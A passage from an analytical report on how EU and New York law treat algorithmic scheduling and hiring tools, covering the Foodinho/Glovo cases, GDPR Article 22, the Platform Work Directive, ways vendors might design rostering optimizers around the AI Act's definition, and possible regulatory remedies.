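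Once a shift began, a program called Jarvis matched couriers with orders. The company listed five inputs: the courier's vehicle and position, the distance to the pickup, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level. Glovo's *Hi, this is Jarvis* (2020) explains that machine learning predicts times and demand, while operations research finds the best assignment every few seconds. The weights for the shift score are known, at least for Florence, but the formula that combines Jarvis's inputs is not.

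The EU definition very probably covers Jarvis, which feeds learned predictions to an optimizer, as version L and Meituan's dispatcher do. It probably does not cover the excellence score, which is a sum with fixed weights. If managers chose those weights, the score is basic data processing, like the hand-written rule (R).

Neither the score nor Jarvis is clearly in the high-risk category on its own, although together they determine most of a courier's working week. The score uses behavior but probably isn't AI. Jarvis probably is AI, but Glovo's *Hi, I'm Jarvis!* states that the system doesn't take couriers' personal information into account, so the company could deny that Jarvis allocates tasks on the basis of behavior or traits. An authority could reasonably answer that the two form one system, or that access to work is part of the terms of a working relationship, but Glovo would contest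 either answer.

Garante Privacy applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no definition of AI, so it didn't have to settle any of this. In 2021 it fined the company 2.6 million euros for several breaches. Its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* explains that both the score and Jarvis made automated decisions without the safeguards the GDPR requires. In 2024 the authority found much the same problem again. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the authority fined the company 5 million euros in a case that concerned over 35,000 couriers. The company then said it would pay a reduced amount and not contest the corrective measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

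### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The rule applies to R and S just as it does to the model trained end to end (N).

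In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to rely on the word "solely" to avoid Article 22. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, which banks use to accept or refuse applicants. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the figure is itself an automated decision if the bank's action depends on it decisively, since otherwise the parties could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. That reasoning applies whether the agency uses a neural network or logistic regression.

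The ruling may help some workers on optimized rosters. Suppose a rostering company runs S online and sends finished rosters to a hospital, where a manager posts nearly all of them unchanged. By analogy with SCHUFA, the roster itself could count as the decision, even though the manager approves it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA's figure was a prediction about one person, whereas a roster is a plan for a group.

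If the hospital runs S itself, the outcome depends on whether the manager's review is real. Garante Privacy relies on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Foodinho cited 198 manual changes to scores and shifts in one week as evidence of human involvement. Garante Privacy replied that this number was tiny for a company with thousands of couriers, and that correcting a score isn't the same as assigning it.

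C would still have to show a significant effect. Couriers could do this fairly easily because they had lost paid work. For someone on a fixed salary, one night shift may not be enough, though months of night shifts might be.

The Boston families would have had a weaker claim under a rule like Article 22, because the district made decisions about schools rather than identified children. Article 22 is poorly suited to cases where an optimizer sets something for a large group and affects each person only indirectly.

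### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for couriers and drivers. It defines an automated decision-making system as one used to "take or support", by electronic means, decisions that significantly affect people doing platform work. These include decisions about access to assignments, pay, working time and account suspension. All six versions of the roster tool qualify if a platform uses them this way. Because the definition covers systems that only support decisions, a manager's approval doesn't end coverage as it can under Article 22.

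Platforms have to tell workers the main parameters a system uses and how important each one is. For its score, Foodinho would have to give workers figures like the Florence weights, which the authority obtained by inspecting the company. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a human review of a decision, and only a person may suspend or close an account. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes these as the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency.

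Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted laws. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

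About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In most countries they can't yet rely on these rights against a private company, because a directive generally binds only states until they pass their own laws to implement it. The European Commission has urged governments to act quickly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

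Even with full implementation, C would gain nothing. A hospital that draws up rosters for its own staff isn't a digital labor platform.

### Discrimination and labor law

Discrimination law applies to every employer, whatever method it uses. In November 2023, a court in Palermo held that three of the score's four criteria were discriminatory: deliveries made, work at peak hours and missed shifts. It ordered Foodinho to plan how to remove their effects. A formula can discriminate without including a protected trait. For example, rewarding work on Saturday evenings disadvantages couriers whose religion or disability prevents them from working then. Garante Privacy added that customers' prejudice can affect the score through their ratings, and that measures of delivery performance can disadvantage people because of age, sex or health.

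But someone has to notice the pattern first. C knows who worked nights this month but may not know that the costs in the table come from, say, each worker's sick days. EU law eases the burden of proof once a worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, but the worker may need months of rosters for the whole ward to gather those facts.

Labor law limits the roster itself. EU rules generally guarantee eleven hours of rest a day and limit the length of night work, and a modeler can add both to S as constraints. These rules protect C from an exhausting schedule, but not from being given an unfair share of the lawful night shifts.

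Some national laws come closer to protecting the people these tools affect. In Germany, works councils have a say in when working hours begin and end, whatever software the employer uses. Since 2022, Italian employers have had to inform workers about fully automated systems used for decisions or monitoring, including the main parameters used to "program or train" them. The word "program" matters for S because nobody trains it. But since the duty covers only fully automated systems, employers have a reason to try to avoid it by adding a manager's signature.

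| Protection | Depends on the tool being AI? | C, on a hospital roster | Courier on a platform | Child whose school opens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Only if the roster reflects behavior or traits, or affects the terms of work | Same conditions | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Only without real human review, and if the effect is significant | Yes, as in the Foodinho decisions | Probably not |
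| Platform Work Directive | No | No | Yes, once in national law | No |
| Discrimination law | No | Yes, with evidence | Yes, with evidence | Yes, for racial discrimination |

The largest gap is therefore in ordinary workplaces. If S isn't AI and a manager genuinely reviews each roster, no EU-wide law on automated decisions clearly entitles B to learn that past lateness raised the penalty S attaches to giving B the early shift. B could ask the hospital for the personal data it holds, which might include that penalty, but would first have to suspect that it exists.

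### Technique or effect

The case for covering solvers starts with their effects on people. B works nights because of past lateness whether S or N produced the roster, and a courier loses the same shift whether a sum or a neural network lowered the score. ICCL likewise objects to the Guidelines' exclusion of learned systems that a basic statistical rule could match. A simple predictor used to decide who gets work affects people as much as a complicated one that makes the same predictions.

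Defenders of a narrower definition can reply that S is less dangerous than N because anyone can read its objective function. N may behave unpredictably in a week unlike any in its training data, while S applies the same formula every time. This difference justifies some of the Act's duties for N, such as those on training data, that would be pointless for S.

But a readable formula only helps people who can see it. Foodinho's scoring formula was very simple, yet the authority still had to carry out an inspection to get the weights. In Boston, parents knew that a computer had helped choose the school times but couldn't tell why their own school's time had changed. Reading the objective function wouldn't have fully answered them, because each school's time depends on all the others, as each worker's shift does in the roster example. Because a solver's formula is readable, an employer can explain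 its results with little effort, which is a better reason to require an explanation than to excuse one.

The same defenders can say that existing law is enough. The Foodinho cases partly support them, because a data protection authority and at least two Italian courts examined the score without needing the AI Act. But this route can be slow. The authority opened its first inspection in July 2019 and issued its first order almost two years later. In November 2024 it found that the company was still making automated decisions without proper safeguards. Most of these laws depend on someone complaining or inspecting after the harm has begun. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before risky processing, but Foodinho hadn't carried one out properly.

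Cost is the most serious objection. Many of the AI start-ups and investors that appliedAI surveyed expected the rules on data governance and risk management to be difficult, and a small firm that sells rostering software could have similar trouble. If all the high-risk duties applied to every solver with a listed use, some vendors would write long documents about test data for programs that don't learn from data. Hospitals would pay for this through higher prices, and some might go back to making rosters in spreadsheets, which can be just as bad for workers.

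These costs come mostly from the duties on vendors. The duties to tell workers that a tool exists, explain its main criteria and have a competent person reconsider a disputed shift cost far less and would have helped the couriers most. They also make sense whatever method the tool uses. Tomić and Štimac recommend organizing AI regulation around the decision model, the data and the interface, because these persist as techniques change. Their proposal concerns AI systems, but S has all three: an objective function with constraints, a table of costs, and a screen on which a manager accepts or changes the roster.

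The argument from effect is therefore convincing for rights to information, explanation and review, but much weaker for duties that address the risks of learned models. The Platform Work Directive already bases workers' rights on the decision, whatever method produced it. Extending similar rights to workers at all employers would protect B and C, and no one would first have to decide whether branch and bound is AI. It would also cover many simple tools, so the law would need a threshold for significant effects, and employers and workers would disagree about whether changes such as one more night shift meet it.

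## Incentives to design or describe tools around the definition, and what authorities can do

As long as some duties apply only to AI, a vendor can save money by designing a tool to fall outside the definition, or by describing it as if it did. Developers already think about this to some extent. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked employees of a large industrial company to classify their own systems under the EU AI Act. Participants found it particularly useful to learn whether a system fell outside the Act, because this could influence future product development.

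Designing a tool to fall outside a legal definition is not wrong in principle, since a law that puts duties on risky designs gives developers a reason to choose safer ones. But when the definition depends on technique, a developer can take a tool outside it without making the tool any safer.

### Four responses to a definition

Suppose a vendor sells version L, in which a trained model predicts each worker's costs from records such as late arrivals, and an exact solver then picks the roster. L is very probably an AI system, and a high-risk one if it allocates shifts based on behavior. A vendor that wants to avoid the resulting duties could respond in four ways.

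| Response | What the vendor does | Likely EU status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the tool | Calls L an "optimization engine" | Unchanged |
| Replace the learned part | Drops the predictions and lets the employer enter the costs, which turns L into S | Disputed, but probably AI |
| Split the pipeline | Sells the predictor and the solver as separate products | Unchanged, if an authority assesses the whole pipeline |
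| Freeze the learned behavior | Turns the trained model into a few fixed rules | Probably AI, because a machine derived the rules from data |

None of these responses reliably takes L outside the EU definition. But the vendor is the first to decide whether its tool meets the definition, and if no authority ever checks, the vendor avoids the whole cost of compliance even if its response has no legal effect.

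Relabeling is the easiest response. It leaves the rosters unchanged, so performance doesn't suffer and nobody is safer. The definition depends on what L does, which a new name can't change. The vendor's description matters more for AI in regulated products such as machinery, where a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes a "safety function" depend on the purpose that the provider determines, and excludes systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". The vendor of an optimizer that plans factory robots' movements therefore has a reason to describe its purpose as shortening production times and to say little about keeping the robots away from workers.

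Replacing the learned part changes the roster. L uses a predicted cost of 7 for B's early shift and puts B on nights, while S uses the 3 in the employer's table and puts C on nights. If 7 is the true figure, S's roster costs 19 and L's costs 17, so the employer loses 2 by giving up the model. If 3 is right, S's roster costs 15 and L's still costs 17, so the employer gains 2. The loss in performance depends on how good the predictions were, and it can be large, as the gains from Sierra Leone's medicine system suggest.

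The vendor avoids the work of governing training data whether or not S is AI, because S has none. It avoids the other duties only if S isn't AI. The result may well be safer, since anyone with access to the cost table can see why B or C works nights. But the employer can still raise B's cost by hand because of past lateness, which would leave B no better off.

To split the pipeline, the vendor could sell the predictor as "absence analytics" and the solver as a planning tool, and let the hospital copy the predicted costs from one to the other. The solver receives the same numbers, so the rosters don't get worse. They may become less safe, because neither product's developers have to test what the two do together. (The file of predicted costs does give an inspector something to read, if the hospital keeps it.)

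Much of the saving may come at the customer's expense. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that connects an analytics product to a shift planner could take on those duties. The EU's Court of Justice has also rejected a similar division under data protection law, treating SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in its own right.

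A vendor that freezes the model only by stopping it from learning after release gains nothing, because the EU definition doesn't require adaptiveness. A vendor could go further and extract a rule from the model, such as "add 4 to the cost of an early shift for anyone who was late more than twice last month". This raises B's cost from 3 to 7, and B works nights as before. The vendor saves money only if an inspector looks at the finished rule and doesn't ask where it came from.

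A frozen rule can perform about as well as the model, at least at first. Google's engineers preferred a seven-line formula to a neural network for their data centers, partly because it performed better. But if the hospital changes its shift times, a rule that nobody retrains may no longer fit. The rule is safer in that B can read and dispute it, but it keeps any bias in the old data while looking like something a manager thought through.

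### Avoidance and legitimate simplification

Motive is a poor way to tell these cases apart. A vendor might replace a neural network with a solver only to escape the Act and still give the hospital a tool its staff can understand. Another might split a product for ordinary engineering reasons and leave workers with less protection.

A better test is whether the change removed the risk that the duties address. A vendor that replaces L with S can fairly stop checking training data. But the duties to inform B and to have a competent person oversee the roster address the risk that a program assigns shifts unfairly based on behavior, and that risk remains if the costs still depend on punctuality. Relabeling and splitting remove neither risk, and freezing removes some of the opacity but not the influence of past data.

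An authority could test a vendor's account by running the old and new versions on a year of past rosters. If a set of "hand-written" rules matches the old model in 50 of 52 weeks, the learned behavior is probably still there. But matching rosters aren't conclusive, because S may choose the same roster for reasons anyone can check. The authority would also have to ask where the numbers came from. The vendor has replaced the model if a manager can derive the 7 in B's row from overtime rates, but has only frozen it if somebody copied the 7 from the old model's output.

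### Calling a solver "AI"

Marketing gives vendors the opposite incentive, because many customers will pay more for AI. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser that had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to incorporate its clients' data into its investment process. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability, and the company agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty.

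Delphia claimed to do something it didn't do, so the case didn't depend on the definition of AI. A vendor that calls S "AI" is safer, because standard AI textbooks cover search and constraint solving. It would repeat Delphia's mistake if it advertised that S "learns what your staff prefer". The risk of calling S "AI-powered" is between the two, since the term is defensible in the textbook sense but many buyers will take it to mean machine learning.

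This kind of marketing makes avoidance harder. A vendor that sells S to hospitals as artificial intelligence and then tells an authority that S is classical software has to explain why the two descriptions differ. The brochure doesn't make S an AI system, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional materials. An advertisement for "AI that rewards reliable staff with better shifts" would therefore be good evidence that the tool allocates work based on behavior.

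### How employers responded in New York City

New York City offers some of the best evidence of what companies do when they can decide for themselves whether a definition covers them. Its Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and candidate notices. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

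The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided theirs was exempt. Others may not have known about the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that complied but not employers that violated the law, because outsiders can't see which tools an employer uses or how it classified them. For the same reason, the study can't show how many employers used the definition to avoid an audit.

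In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The researchers also found an employer that had published an audit but argued, in a long disclaimer, that its tool wasn't covered.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. It also points out that hand-set weights fall outside the definition even if people chose them in order to discriminate.

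This gives employers a clear reason to replace a learned model with S, but the justifications on record are simpler. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported in September 2023 that several clients of one auditor had shelved their audits after the city issued its final rule. The clients said that people were involved enough in their decisions for the tool not to count. Other companies had discussed leaving New York candidates out of automated screening, and some may have reasoned that they had to show audit results only to candidates. Saying that a recruiter makes the decision is presumably cheaper than rebuilding the software.

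Officials did little to test such claims. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the two years to June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Three-quarters of the test calls they made about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

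The 17 problems were in companies' published audits. Employers that considered themselves exempt had nothing for the department to review, so enforcement probably reached them even less. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. A demonstration could help a great deal because it can show whether recruiters ever look past the tool's top-ranked candidates.

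The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a new analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. It also discusses the commissioner's power to issue subpoenas, but mainly in connection with consumer protection law. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that Local Law 144 itself gave the department no proactive power to investigate. It is therefore unclear how much the department can demand from an employer that says its hiring tool is exempt.

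### How a dispute under the EU AI Act would proceed

The EU has no comparable record, because the Act's high-risk duties for employment don't apply yet. No authority could have fined a vendor for using an optimizer to avoid them.

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor sells S to a hospital and treats it as ordinary software, although the costs include a penalty for past lateness. B works nights because of that penalty and objects. The dispute would probably go like this:

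1. The vendor decides first. It doesn't have to ask anyone, file anything or write down its reasons before concluding that S isn't AI. The hospital has duties of its own and should form its own view, but it will probably rely on the vendor's.
2. B complains to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can do this. But B first has to learn that the tool exists, and the Act's duty to inform workers applies only if S is a high-risk AI system.
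3. The authority asks for information. Records might include the code, the contract, sales brochures, the hospital's cost tables and perhaps a lawyer's memo.
4. The authority decides whether S is an AI system and whether its use is high-risk. If both are true, it can order the vendor to comply, and can restrict or withdraw the product if the vendor refuses.
5. The authority may impose a fine, and the vendor may go to court.

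The vendor's best procedural argument comes at the third step. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers of AI systems, and the vendor denies being one. That denial shouldn't stop the authority from asking for information, because otherwise a vendor could defeat any investigation by denying that its product is AI. But the vendor could still dispute how much it has to hand over.

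Under the Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, authorities can request information and inspect premises. For high-risk AI systems only, the Act adds access to data sets and, as a last resort, source code. An authority would need less than that for S, because it could learn most of what matters from the objective function, the constraints and an explanation of the lateness penalty.

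Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaching most duties, and at 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one. A vendor with a turnover of 20 million euros would therefore risk at most 600,000 euros for ignoring the high-risk duties and 200,000 euros for misleading the authority about what S does.

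The actual fine would probably be much smaller. An authority has to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, and the European Commission's Guidelines are unclear enough about solvers for a vendor to make an honest mistake. A vendor could show that its mistake was honest much more easily if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

### "Not high-risk" and "not AI"

A vendor can also accept that its tool is AI and has a listed use, but claim it isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Act regulates this claim far more closely than the claim that a tool isn't AI.

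| | "Listed use, but not high-risk" | "Not an AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before sale | Required | Not required |
| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| What an authority can ask to see | The assessment | Whatever records the vendor happens to have |
| Special procedure for checking the claim | Article 80 | None |
| Special fine for misclassifying on purpose | Yes | No, only fines for the duties breached |

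In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the registration requirement to reduce the burden on companies, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. In recital 22 of the amending regulation, they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and confirm that providers must document their assessment and that national authorities should be able to request it.

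If an authority doubts such an assessment, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification, as the text quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Article 80* shows. The authority can use the EU database to decide what to check, under a paragraph that activeMind.legal reproduces. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider faces fines if it doesn't bring a misclassified system into compliance within the period the authority sets, or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A provider can therefore avoid a fine for an honest mistake by correcting it in time, but correction probably doesn't protect a provider that misclassified its system deliberately.

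The claim that a tool isn't AI goes further and removes every duty under the Act, yet it requires no paperwork. A cautious vendor that treats its rostering solver as AI and registers it is easy for an authority to find, while a competitor that sells nearly the same solver as ordinary software doesn't appear in the database.

### Reaching the Court of Justice

If the authority decides that S is AI, the vendor can challenge the decision in a national court. That court can ask the Court of Justice what Article 3(1) means, and generally has to ask if its own ruling can't be appealed, unless the answer is already clear. The national court then applies the Court of Justice's interpretation to S. The same question can arise in a private lawsuit, for example if B sues the hospital for an explanation under Article 86 and the hospital replies that S isn't AI.

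One of the Bulgarian references, C-806/24, began with a private lawsuit of this kind. The phone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic fee calculation, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia court's first question, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is whether the customer has a right to know which elements and parameters produced the invoices.

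The Court of Justice can answer this without interpreting Article 3(1). Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk AI systems with a listed use, and phone billing isn't on the list. The Sofia court also sent its questions in November 2024, when most of the Act, including Article 86, did not yet apply. Even if the Court ruled on whether the billing software is AI, the ruling would probably be more relevant to the hand-written rule (R) than to S.

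The other Bulgarian case, on accident-simulation software, may be decided solely on whether the software falls in the high-risk category, so a solver vendor can't count on either case to settle its legal position.

### Possible remedies

The European Commission could act fastest by updating its Guidelines, which requires no new legislation. It could add an integer-programming solver and simulated annealing to the examples, and state that a rule derived from data doesn't become human-defined when somebody freezes it. Practitioners would probably use such examples. In the larger part of a study by Schnitzer and colleagues, the 67 participants opened definitions and examples more than other kinds of help.

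Better guidelines would still not bind the courts, and each clear exclusion would give vendors a new way to design around the definition. For example, if the Commission excluded exact solvers by name, vendors would have a reason to put one at the end of their pipelines. When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, it listed the guidelines it was preparing. The list included guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which could address split products, but no revision of the guidelines on the definition.

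Another option is a recorded self-assessment. A vendor whose software has a listed use, but who believes it is not AI, would write down why and show the document to an authority on request. For S, a page would be enough to state what the program minimizes, which constraints it follows, where the costs come from, and whether anyone used a trained model to set them. The last two points would expose most frozen rules and split pipelines. An authority could also compare the page with the brochure, and could fine the vendor for misleading information if an answer was false.

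The study by Schnitzer and colleagues suggests how to design the form. In its first part, 11 practitioners classified their own systems with an online tool while researchers watched. They often found it hard to tell whether a system met the definition of AI, and only half of those who later answered a questionnaire felt confident using the tool on their own. One yes-or-no question asked whether the system infers responses "rather than following only fixed rules". A vendor of S could honestly answer either way. Participants liked being able to explain uncertain answers in their own words, and the researchers found that these explanations improved documentation. All participants worked for one company with over 100,000 employees, so a small rostering firm might find the task harder.

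A self-assessment would create a record with little effort, though it wouldn't stop a vendor from reasoning its way to a convenient answer. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make self-assessment compulsory, because the Act can't currently impose duties on software outside its definition. Public hospitals could ask vendors for a self-assessment when they buy software, without waiting for an amendment.

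A rebuttable presumption would go further by treating any software with a listed use as AI unless the vendor proved otherwise. R's vendor could easily show that a person wrote the rule. S's vendor would have a much harder time, so in practice most disputed cases would be resolved in favor of coverage. The presumption would also help with null compliance. If an authority knew that a hospital used software to allocate shifts by behavior, missing documents would be evidence of a breach unless the vendor had shown that the tool was exempt.

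The drawback is again the cost to small vendors, who would also have to pay for the proof. Limiting the presumption to the duties on information, explanation and human oversight would avoid most of that cost.

Defining tools by their effect would make all four responses pointless, because it wouldn't matter how L works, what the vendor calls it or how many products it comes in. But New York's experience suggests that companies would then dispute how much effect their tools have. The employers in Fleischer-Black's report mostly said their tools weren't influential enough to be covered by Local Law 144, rather than denying that the tools used AI. The law makes that argument easier by setting a high threshold for a tool's influence.

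An effect-based law therefore needs a low threshold, like those in the Platform Work Directive and Colorado's new law, so that a hospital can't escape its duties by having a manager approve every roster.
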